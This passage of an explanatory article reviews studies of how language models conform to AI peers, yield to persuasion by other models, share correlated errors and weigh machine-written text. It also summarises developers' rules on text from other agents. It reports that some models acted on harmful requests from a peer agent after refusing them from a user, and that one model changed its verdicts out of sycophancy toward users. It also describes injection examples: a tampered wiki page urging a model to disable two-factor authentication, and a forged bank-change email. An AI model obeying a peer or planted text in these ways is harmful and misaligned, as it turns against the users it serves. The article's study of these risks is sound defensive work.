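The researchers also had one of the seven peers give the right answer. An ally like this almost eliminated the pressure on Asch's volunteers, but made little difference to the models on average. With unlabelled peers, the conformity rate was 13.3% without an ally and 14.1% with one. Smaller models generally abandoned the wrong answer only when the correct peers approached or became a majority.

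The ally's identity could even make models give in more often. Models that answered immediately gave in to a unanimous AI majority 17.4% of the time. The rate was 16.9% when one AI peer dissented, but rose to 20.0% when the dissenter was human. That rise is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. But the same pattern was stronger for colours and model families, so it is probably not just chance.

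Soffer and colleagues worry about a case in which several AI reviewers approve a change, a human reviewer objects, and an AI agent decides whose comments to act on. Their results suggest that the agent should reason before deciding. When models reasoned, the presence of a correct human lowered their conformity to the AI majority from 8.1% to 6.9%.

### Does a four-point rise matter?

The rise is small by human standards. In a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose 26 points, from 32% to 58%, when the wrong majority belonged to the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when it belonged to another group. The rise for models facing AI peers was about four points. However, the human participants answered in public and had reputations to protect, which models don't have.

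Suppose a model can answer 1,000 questions correctly on its own, and seven peers labeled as AI all give the same wrong answer to 50 of them. At the rates in the study, the model would switch to the wrong answer on about nine questions. It would switch on about seven if the peers had no labels and six if they were labeled as human. The AI label therefore adds two or three errors per thousand questions, and most of the errors come from showing the model a wrong consensus, however the peers are labeled.

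Even that overstates the harm, because the test can't show any benefit. It only includes questions that the model answers correctly alone, and the majority is always wrong. If AI peers are usually right, a model that follows them more readily could gain more correct answers than it loses. But similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among seven of them is weaker evidence than seven independent answers would be.

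A difference of a few points could matter more when agents work in a long chain and each passes on its errors, or when an outsider can choose the labels. Agents may also form groups without any labels. Soffer and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents called themselves "the swarm" and came under strong pressure to follow the group's norms. Security researchers also report that some models have acted on harmful requests from a peer agent after refusing the same requests from a user.

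The 17.4% figure may not hold for current models. The newest models in the study, from the Gemma 3 family, date from March 2025, and larger models gave in less often. With unlabelled peers, the four models with at least 27 billion parameters gave in about 7% of the time, compared with 28% for the two smallest.

Peers still influence newer models when the task calls for judgement. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Opus on decisions in a financial audit. A peer's view shifted the agent's judgement in 11 of 12 model settings, and in most GPT-6 settings it had as much effect as a challenge from the senior partner. The study compared roles, such as partner, peer and client, so it does not show whether an AI peer has more influence than a human one.

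### Human and AI partners in games

In the trust game, a standard experiment in economics, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner may return any part of it. A player who sends $6 and gets back half of the resulting $18 ends up with $13, but only $4 if the partner returns nothing.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna play this game. Most models sent more money to a human partner than to an AI agent. Vicuna 33B sent humans $0.40 more than it sent a partner with no description, and sent AI agents $0.84 less.

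The amount sent in the trust game measures generosity as well as trust. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average, but it still sent $6.30 in a version where the partner could return nothing. People sent $6.00 and $3.60. Most of GPT-4's money was apparently a gift, so models that sent more to humans may have been more generous to them without trusting them more. Each model also played the role of a person with a name, an age and a job, so a human partner belonged to its own group. The result may therefore reflect the same tendency to favor one's own group as in the conformity study, where the models' instructions described them as AI assistants.

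In a newer paper, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 AI agents divide points between two others. The agents could get nothing back, so expected repayment could not explain any favouritism. When the agents belonged to two arbitrary groups, they favoured their own. In one version, their average choice was close to giving 15 points to a member of their own group and 9 to an outsider, when they could have given each 12. This favouritism disappeared when the instructions said that the other group was human. In both this experiment and the conformity study, models mostly did not treat people the way they treated other outsiders.

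Models also distinguish between AI partners. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested four models in a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The models' willingness to cooperate changed significantly when the prompt said they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent".

What a model associates with its partner may matter more than whether the partner is a machine. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, asked GPT-4.1 to predict what share of the tripled money the second player would return to various senders, including an AI, a doctor and several public figures. The average prediction ranged from 30% to 45%. In a separate test with invented senders, the researchers fitted

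share returned = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086WC

where W is 1 for a warm sender and C is 1 for a competent one. A competent but cold sender could expect 20% back, a warm but incompetent one 35%, and one with both qualities 45%. If models see other AI systems as competent but cold, they might follow them on a logic puzzle and still be less generous to them in a game. None of these studies tested that explanation.

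### Can training text create these attitudes?

Models could learn such attitudes from what people write about AI and its users. In October 2026, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson tested part of this idea in *Social Priors* by changing what a model read about people who use AI assistants. They generated four matched sets of about 12,000 documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The sets described the same kinds of task but gave users different motives. In the "prosocial" set, most users wanted to help others, and in the "antisocial" set, most wanted to exploit them. In the other two, users pursued legitimate personal goals or just wanted to finish a task.

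The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3 32B on each set and had them play the trust game. In some rounds, the model first saw ten of its partner's past exchanges. In others, a random device determined how much the partner returned. The table shows how much of the $10 each copy sent.

| Who decided the return | Past behaviour | Prosocial copy sent | Antisocial copy sent |
|---|---|---|---|
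| A person | Generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial copy mainly distrusted people, especially users of AI assistants, even when their records were good. When there was no record, it also sent less to people and AI users than the prosocial copy did, with a smaller difference for AI agents. Text about human motives can therefore change how a model treats people relative to machines, even if the text doesn't discuss whether machines are reliable.

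The effects extended beyond the game. The antisocial copy inferred bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a simulated fishery, five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubled each month up to that limit. If each agent caught 10 tons, the stock recovered fully. An antisocial agent placed among four ordinary ones caught an average of 23 tons in the first month. None of the 15 groups with an antisocial agent sustained the fishery for a year, compared with 14 of 15 groups that had a prosocial agent instead.

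When antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the view of users in those documents 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Training on stories about misbehaving AI did not have the same effect, so the descriptions of users themselves seem to matter.

The effect on behaviour is less consistent. Both copies sent more money to strangers than the original model, which suggests that the extra training changed more than their view of users. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 3.1 32B, the antisocial copy again sent less to an unfamiliar person than the prosocial one ($1.10 against $3.40), but it expected slightly more back.

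The experiment shows that descriptions in training text can create an attitude towards people, but it doesn't show that today's models acquired theirs this way. Real text mixes many motives, and later training may strengthen or weaken the effect of what a model has read. Soffer and colleagues note that developers' published guidelines specify which agents' instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight it should give another agent's answer. To find out whether such text also affects how readily models follow AI peers, researchers could train copies of a model on matched documents about reliable and unreliable AI agents, then give them the conformity test.

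## How easily does one model change another's mind?

In the conformity tests, peers gave an answer without reasons. When another model argues for a wrong answer, small models often abandon a correct one, in some tests almost every time. In a recent legal experiment, the most resistant model changed its verdict in only about one case in ten. These experiments don't show whether models trust AI-written arguments more than human ones.

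### Persuasion and resistance

The usual experiment has a persuader model and a listener model:

1. The listener answers a question alone.
2. The persuader writes an argument for a different answer, the target.
3. The listener reads the argument and answers again.

The switch rate is the share of questions on which the listener adopts the target. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, define persuasion success P and resistance R as

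P = (1/N) × Σ 1[listener's final answer = target]

R = 1 − P

where N is the number of questions and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The formula ignores the listener's first answer, so it also counts cases in which the listener would have chosen the target anyway. It also treats a switch to a third answer as resistance.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems. It uses only questions on which the listener's first answer differs from the target, and it counts separately how often the listener adopts the target, keeps its answer or does something else. If those counts are 30, 60 and 10 out of 100, R is 70%, although the listener kept its answer only 60% of the time.

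Ju and colleagues tested 1,919 facts, each paired with a false alternative, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. Each model argued with a copy of itself. Without any advice on strategy, Falcon 3 7B accepted the false answer 68% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 44% and Llama 3.1 8B 29%. GPT-4o accepted it 11% to 24% of the time, depending on the subject.

A low persuasion score can mean that the listener is resistant or that the persuader hardly tried. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on 15 persuaders, with GPT-4.1-mini as the listener wherever a test needed one. In the test adapted from Ju's work, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of defending it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median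 of 63% for all persuaders. Sol may have defended the more plausible claims, but its low overall score reflects how often it declined to defend the claim more than a lack of skill.

The nine tests also ranked the persuaders very differently. Among the eight reliable tests, the correlation between two rankings averaged only 0.25. A model's persuasion score on one test is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

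### Which listeners give way?

Larger and more capable models are usually harder to persuade. When Zhao and colleagues had seven models argue with one another, the weaker models changed position more often, while the persuading model's strength made little difference.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in law. The judge models first decided 15 difficult appeal cases from the facts alone. They then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side they had ruled against, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to their verdict. The table shows how often they changed their verdict.

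| Judge model | Fresh prompt | Reply to its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking on | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |

Gemini's few changes may be little more than random variation, as in the test that reversed the order of the parties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict five times as often when it could see its earlier decision, although one might expect a visible commitment to make a model more consistent. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy. The argument looked like an objection from a user, and Claude may have been deferring to the user rather than responding to the argument. Buyl and colleagues found that friendly small talk beforehand can also make a model easier to persuade.

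Reasoning makes listeners somewhat harder to persuade. On factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that turning on a listener's thinking mode lowered the rate at which it switched answers by 3.4 percentage points on average, and by 10.4 points when the persuader also sent its own reasoning. Telling ordinary models to think step by step helped less. In the legal experiment, the version of a model with more reasoning changed its verdict less often in only 19 of 30 comparisons, which is weak evidence of a benefit.

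Models in Zhao's study were easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on questions of fact, but the opinion task was also easier for the persuader. A listener that supported or opposed a claim only had to become neutral, while a listener answering a factual question had to give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models multiple-choice questions about professional subjects and safety, then put them through three rounds of appeals for a different answer. The appeals were misleading if the first answer was right, and argued for the correct answer if it was wrong. On average, the models dropped 79% of their right answers on professional subjects and 52% on safety. They also accepted fewer valid corrections on safety (54%, against 93% on professional subjects), so they were less likely to change their answers there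 but not much better at telling good arguments from bad.

Newer models were not always more resistant. On safety questions, Llama 3 8B gave up 81% of its right answers, and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, gave up 94%. Tan and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences made the newer versions more agreeable, though they did not test this. All nine models date from 2023 and 2024.

### What makes an argument work?

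Much of an argument's effect on a model can come from its length and from repetition. The reasoning models in Zhao's study produced a long chain of reasoning before writing their argument. When they sent only the argument, they persuaded the listener 46.3% of the time, and when they sent the reasoning as well, 65.8%. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with other material:

| Sent with the argument | Persuasion rate |
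|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced most of the gain that real reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion produced more. Content still mattered, because another model's reasoning made the argument less persuasive, probably by contradicting it. The correct answer was always option A and the target was always option D, so position bias may have affected the rates. When the researchers swapped these positions, the rates changed but the differences between models stayed similar.

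Tan and colleagues also found that repetition works well on small models. Seven open models dropped 76% of their right answers when the persuader merely insisted that another answer was correct, and 74% when it added evidence. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, evidence raised the figure from 32% to 41%. These two also accepted more valid corrections with evidence (86%) than without it (78%). Stronger models seem to respond more to the content of an argument, so adding evidence can help correct them or, if it is invented, mislead them.

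Ju and colleagues tried eleven strategies from psychology, including flattery, appeals to authority and fluent writing. Asking for fluent writing raised Falcon's success from 68% to 76% and Llama's from 29% to 41%, while flattery lowered success for all four models. No strategy worked best for every model and subject, so the researchers trained persuaders to choose their own strategies by rewarding arguments that had worked over those that had failed.

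The paper reports a significant improvement, but its results are modest. When the trained persuader chose its own strategy, success rose by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.6 for Falcon, and fell by 3.6 for Qwen. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) reports more success with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the persuader for moving the listener towards its position. A persuader with 3 billion parameters became about as persuasive as far larger models, and the improvement carried over to listeners it had not trained against.

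### Two advocates and a judge

A model that reads only one side has no opposing argument to compare it with. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge model reads both arguments before picking the winner. Researchers hope that a weak judge can recognise the better case even when it could not find the answer alone. In an encouraging early result, Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges choose correct answers.

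The legal experiment shows how much such a judge can depend on who argues. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of the 15 cases, and the researchers assigned them to sides at random. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n cases against each other, the judge's persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / (2n)

If an advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, p = |75 − 25|/200 = 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, and p would be near 0 for a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocates. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the judge.

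A good judge should be open to better arguments, so a high value is not necessarily a fault. Two law graduates also compared the arguments and, like the judge models, both rated GPT-5.1's the most persuasive. The judge models consistently rated GPT-4o's the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their verdicts are an unreliable standard.

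Being little affected by the choice of advocate can also be a fault in a judge. GPT-5 nano on minimal reasoning was the least affected, but it changed its verdict about four times in five after a one-sided argument and was the most sensitive to the order of the parties. It probably couldn't tell which argument was stronger.

This experiment cannot show whether debate leads a model to the truth, because the appeal judges in these cases had disagreed. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models discuss questions with known answers, without a judge. On trivia, Llama 3.1 70B raised the smaller 8B model to its level when the 70B model went second, but the 8B model pulled it down when the order was reversed.

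On questions that required several steps of common-sense reasoning, discussion improved accuracy whichever model went first. When the 8B model went first, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 78.7% and the 70B model's from 74.5% to 78.2%. When the 70B model went first, the gains were smaller, and the two finished at 72.2% and 74.2%. Discussion can therefore correct errors, but the models don't reliably settle on the stronger one's answer.

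### Why resistance alone is a poor goal

Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions and hears the opposing case each time. It drops 21 right answers and corrects 18 wrong ones, so it ends at

70 − 21 + 18 = 67

If the model never changed an answer in response to an argument, its resistance would rise from 61% to 100%, but it would still have only 70 of 100 answers right. If it dropped only seven right answers and still corrected 18 wrong ones, it would have 81 right, even though its resistance would be only 75%.

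More generally, let A be the model's initial accuracy, d the share of its right answers that it drops and c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × c − A × d

In the example, c is 0.6 and d is 0.3, so accuracy changes by 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.03. With the same c and d, a model can gain more if its initial accuracy is lower. For example, a model that started at 50% would gain 15 points.

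This also changes how to read the GPT-4o results in the study by Tan and colleagues. GPT-4o was right on 55.9% of the professional questions at first and on 27.3% after three rounds of misleading appeals, so it kept about half of its right answers. The 27.3% is a share of all questions, although the paper describes it as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct answer. GPT-4o also accepted 85.3% of valid corrections. If it were shown the opposing case on every question, it would end up right on about 65%, nine points higher than at the start.

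Final accuracy can also mislead, so a fair test has to report both how often a model drops right answers and how often it accepts corrections. Llama 3.1 8B dropped 97% of its right answers and accepted 99% of corrections, so it hardly distinguishes good arguments from bad. By the same calculation, its accuracy would still rise from 37% to 63%, but only because it was wrong so often at the start.

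### Training models to resist and accept

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to both accept and resist persuasion. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and write several alternative replies at each turn, some more accepting and some more resistant. Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer that followed from it later in the conversation. Training made the higher-scoring reply more likely than its alternative. The balanced version used equal amounts of accepting and resisting.

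The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new conversations. In half of them it had to keep a right answer, and in the other half it had to correct a wrong one.

| Training | Kept right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

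Training the 70B model only to resist persuasion nearly destroyed its ability to accept corrections and didn't help it keep its right answers, though it did help two smaller models keep theirs. Balanced training, which teaches a model both to resist and to accept persuasion, made the 70B model better at keeping right answers and at accepting corrections. It also nearly removed the effect of which model spoke first when the 70B model discussed trivia with the 8B model, which had no such training.

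The researchers could predict about 96% of a balanced 8B model's decisions about whether to switch answers using only the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. The model had learned to choose the answer it rated as more plausible. This works when plausible answers tend to be true, but a plausible false answer could still make it switch.

Tan and colleagues found a less clear advantage for balanced training. On safety questions, Llama 3.1 8B dropped 94% of its right answers before this training. Training it only to resist cut this to 0.7%, but the model then accepted only 1.2% of corrections. After balanced training, it dropped 14% of its right answers and accepted 70% of corrections. On professional subjects, the model with balanced training still dropped 74% of its right answers.

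Which version is better depends on how often the arguments are right. Both versions answered about 90% of the safety questions correctly before seeing any arguments. If they were always shown an argument against their answer, most of the arguments would be wrong, and the resistant version would be more accurate, at about 90% compared with 84% for the balanced version. If half of the arguments were valid corrections, as in Stengel-Eskin's test, the balanced version would be right 78% of the time and the resistant version 50%.

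Prompting is an easier remedy with a similar trade-off. Zhao and colleagues told listeners to check an argument's logic and evidence and to look for empty rhetoric. The listeners switched to wrong answers less often, but the researchers warn that the instruction can also make a model reject useful corrections.

### Are AI-written arguments more persuasive to models?

None of these experiments compares how well AI-written and human-written arguments of the same quality persuade a model. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write their appeals and call for tests with appeals written by people. One of the nine tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues comes closer, because models rewrite human texts to make them more persuasive. But a program trained on human judgements scores the result, so the test doesn't measure whether the text changes a model's answer.

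A model that drops half of its right answers after reading AI-written arguments might drop just as many after reading human-written ones. The model may not treat the arguments as machine-written. In the legal experiment, for instance, some came as messages from a user.

A direct test would have people and models argue for the same answers, using the same points and about the same number of words. Human readers could check that both sets of arguments were equally good. The models being tested would then read each argument with no author label, with a true label, and with a false label, to separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the stated author. Half of the arguments would have to support the correct answer, to distinguish trust from gullibility.

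## How much should a model trust machine-written text?

A model should rely on a text as far as the text is likely to be right about the matter at hand, whoever wrote it. This standard comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, who had to decide how far to rely on automatic systems. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe two ways of getting this wrong. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, as the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did when they relied on a faulty navigation system until the ship ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when some paper-mill operators refused to use automatic controllers.

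A language model misuses a text if it repeats an invented dosage from it, and disuses a text if it rejects a valid correction because a machine wrote it. General suspicion of AI text would therefore prevent some misuse but cause more disuse. Lee and See also point out that reliance is often a matter of degree. A model can pass on a claim with a warning or look for a second source before acting. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a check would take, but it first has to work out how much the text should change its belief.

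### Evidence as odds

Probability theory gives a rule for this:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how much likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A source that endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so its endorsement takes a claim from even odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the claim had started at 1 to 99, the same endorsement would take it to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. A model can therefore trust this source and still rate a surprising claim from it as probably false.

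A source can be right most of the time and still be uninformative. If 80% of the claims in circulation are true, a model that endorses everything is right 80% of the time. But it endorses true and false claims equally often (a ratio of 1), so its endorsement shouldn't change anyone's mind. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this in the persuasion experiments, where it gave in to valid and misleading arguments almost equally often (a ratio of 0.99/0.97 = 1.02).

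Under the rule, whether a person or a machine wrote the report matters only if it changes one of the two probabilities.

### What an authorship label adds

Suppose that on some question human writers are 90% reliable and models are 80% reliable, for true and false claims alike. The likelihood ratios are then 9 and 4. A reader who starts at even odds and knows only whether a human or a model wrote a claim should be 90% confident in the human's claim and 80% confident in the model's.

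If the reader has a check that 99% of true claims and only 1% of false claims pass, passing multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 99, and failing divides them by 99.

| What the reader knows | Claim labelled human | Claim labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 90% | 80% |
| The label, and the claim passed the check | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| The label, and the claim failed the check | 8.3% | 3.9% |

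The label makes a difference of ten percentage points when the reader knows nothing else, and much less after the check. This fits the label experiments, in which the stated author affected how models rated medical answers but hardly affected how they rated the logic of a comment.

The check has to catch the kind of error that the author tends to make. If a model's false claims usually sound plausible, a reader that tests only for plausibility will accept them, and the label will remain almost as useful as it was without the check. The label also has to be accurate. If models wrote half of the texts labelled as human, those texts would be 85% reliable on average, and the label's advantage would shrink from ten points to five. The figures here are invented, and on some questions the models would be the more reliable source.

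### When sources share their mistakes

If two independent sources, each 80% reliable, endorse a claim that started at even odds, the odds rise to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a 94% probability. If the sources are two copies of one model that always err together, the odds rise only to 4 to 1, the same as with one source, because the second copy would have agreed with the first whether the claim was true or false.

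Most pairs of models fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the second source repeats the first one's verdict 60% of the time and otherwise judges independently. Both endorse a true claim with probability 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.736, and a false one with probability 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.136. When both endorse a claim, the odds that it is true rise only to 5.4 to 1, much closer to the odds from one source than from two independent sources.

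For a larger group, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Five agents at ρ = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent agents. Adding agents soon helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. A thousand agents at ρ = 0.6 still count as fewer than 1.7. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates whose errors have the same spread, but only a rough guide for votes.

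*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.9%, although the companies have announced no direct link between them. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent opinions.

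The same study found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, possibly because the questions they still get wrong are those with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. A user who consults only the best models could therefore get less protection from a second opinion than expected.

In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of them was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time but made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

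The study concludes that voting does not help, because the best single model scored 90.5%. But identifying that model required the answer key. For a user who doesn't know which model is best, the vote may still be better than picking one at random.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it with high confidence, so a reader could not have relied on their confidence to spot the error. The sample is very small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that agreement between model families is not in itself evidence of correctness. That is too strong by the odds rule, because agreement is evidence whenever models are more likely to agree on a claim if it is true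 than if it is false, though shared errors can make the evidence weak.

A figure such as 87% covers only the questions that models got wrong, so it does not show how often they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure:

correlated wrong-answer agreement = pairs of runs with the same wrong answer / pairs of runs with at least one wrong answer

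Suppose two models answer a question five times each, which gives 25 pairs with one run from each model. One model is wrong twice and the other three times, always with the same wrong answer. Both are right in 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, so at least one is wrong in the other 19. Both are wrong in 2 × 3 = 6 of those 19, so the measure is 6/19, or 32%.

The researchers compare this value with a baseline that accounts for each model's error rate and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. This keeps two models from looking unusually similar just because a question has one tempting wrong option. The correction helps identify which models are alike, but the uncorrected figure is better for a reader who wants to know what is true, because a shared mistake is equally misleading whatever caused it.

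A model can also share mistakes with the model that wrote the text. If a copy of the same model wrote a claim, the reader finding it plausible adds little independent evidence that it is true. Agreement with a text from its own family should therefore raise a model's confidence less than agreement with an equally accurate model from outside it. In the conformity experiments, however, models gave way more readily to their own family than to GPT models.

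### Should models ignore who wrote a text?

One reason to ignore authorship is that penalizing text labeled as AI-written is unfair to writers who disclose their use of AI, since those who hide it escape the penalty. Labels are also easy to forge, and even an accurate label can be a poor guide to honesty. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI generation does not make content untrustworthy. Someone may use AI only to remove the background from a photograph, and a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context.

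But hiding the author's identity would still disadvantage people who write without AI, because it removes the penalty for an AI label but not the preference for AI prose. To protect human authors, a developer would also have to correct that preference, for example by having the judge compare the facts in each text before it sees the wording.

The argument for considering authorship is that people and models can differ in reliability, motive and accountability. Marchal and colleagues note that human experts owe some of their credibility to peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. A doctor who invents a dosage can lose the right to practise, but a model faces no such penalty. Models can also produce text much faster than people. A seller can have a model write a thousand favourable reviews in an afternoon, so a thousand reviews are weaker evidence than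 they were when each took a customer some time to write. A model that ignored authorship would give the seller's reviews the same weight as reviews from real customers.

These differences only partly follow the division between human and machine writing. A doctor who signs a letter drafted by a model is responsible for it, but an anonymous human commenter usually can't be held responsible for a comment. The label "AI-written" covers text by GPT-3.5 and by much more accurate models released years later. A reader would benefit more from knowing which person or model wrote the text, from what evidence, on whose behalf, and who will answer for mistakes.

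Authorship should matter least when the reader can check the text itself, and most for testimony, such as a report of what a patient said or what a laboratory measured, because the reader has to depend on the source. Even then, an "AI" label alone justifies only adjusting trust based on error rates for that kind of task.

### Developers' rules on text from other agents

The rules that developers publish for their models mainly cover which instructions a model should follow. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude takes instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals who build products with Claude) and users. A person or a machine can be an operator or a user, depending on their role in the conversation. Other agents, documents, search results and the output of software tools are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains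 instructions, Claude should take note of them without obeying them.

The same applies between copies of Claude. A copy that directs others acts as their operator or user, so they should follow its instructions. It should treat the results they send back as information to assess, even if those results contain instructions.

Anthropic also advises that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Claude should apply the same values and judgement to other AI systems as to humans in the same role, while remaining "sensitive to relevant differences between humans and AIs". This is close to calibrated trust, because scepticism depends on the quality of the source, with no fixed reduction in trust for machine-written text.

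Claude can sometimes act on a message without knowing who wrote it. If text in a user's message is presented as coming from the operator, Claude should normally give it only as much trust as it gives the user. But if the text contains a request to be more careful, for instance to stop swearing, Claude can comply, because it would follow that request from any user.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages are at the bottom, with no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. Even delegated authority has limits. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell readers to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should stop and ask the user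 to confirm. The odds rule supports this, because such instructions are much more likely on a compromised page than on a genuine one, and are therefore evidence of tampering.

The 2025 version also tells the model to consider how far it can trust a tool and any party it would contact through that tool. A new version followed on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, though manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category. The section that contained the advice on tools now has a lower level of authority, so users can explicitly override it.

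Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the new version of the Model Spec also has a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

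A ban on obeying outside text protects a model from hidden commands but not from false claims. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and a forged email says the supplier has changed banks. The email gives no instruction, but an agent that believes it will send the money to the forger while following its user's request. To avoid this, the agent has to judge whether the claim is true, perhaps by checking the bank details against an earlier invoice.

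### Tracing claims to their sources

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose ways to make such judgements easier. They focus on "epistemic agents", AI systems that pursue knowledge on their own and influence what others believe. They want these agents to be competent, open to correction and honest about the limits of their knowledge.

For Marchal and colleagues, competence includes judging how much other agents know and how far to trust them. Current tests mostly check whether an answer matches its cited sources. The researchers would also test whether an agent can examine the whole chain through which information reached it. Some tests would include malicious agents or a missing digital signature, and the agent being tested would have to reject the information, flag it or warn the user.

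To be open to correction, an agent should keep a record of the evidence behind its conclusions. On request, it should be able to explain how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would prove it wrong. Communication between agents would also leave a record:

1. Agent A sends a question to agent B, with its own credentials and the purpose of the question. The credentials might identify its owner, the model version and its main training data.
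2. Agent B returns a signed answer and a summary of how it reached it, including its sources and the weight it gave them.
3. The system keeps both messages in a log that nobody can alter.
4. If two trustworthy agents contradict each other, a third agent examines their logs and gives a verdict, which also goes on record.

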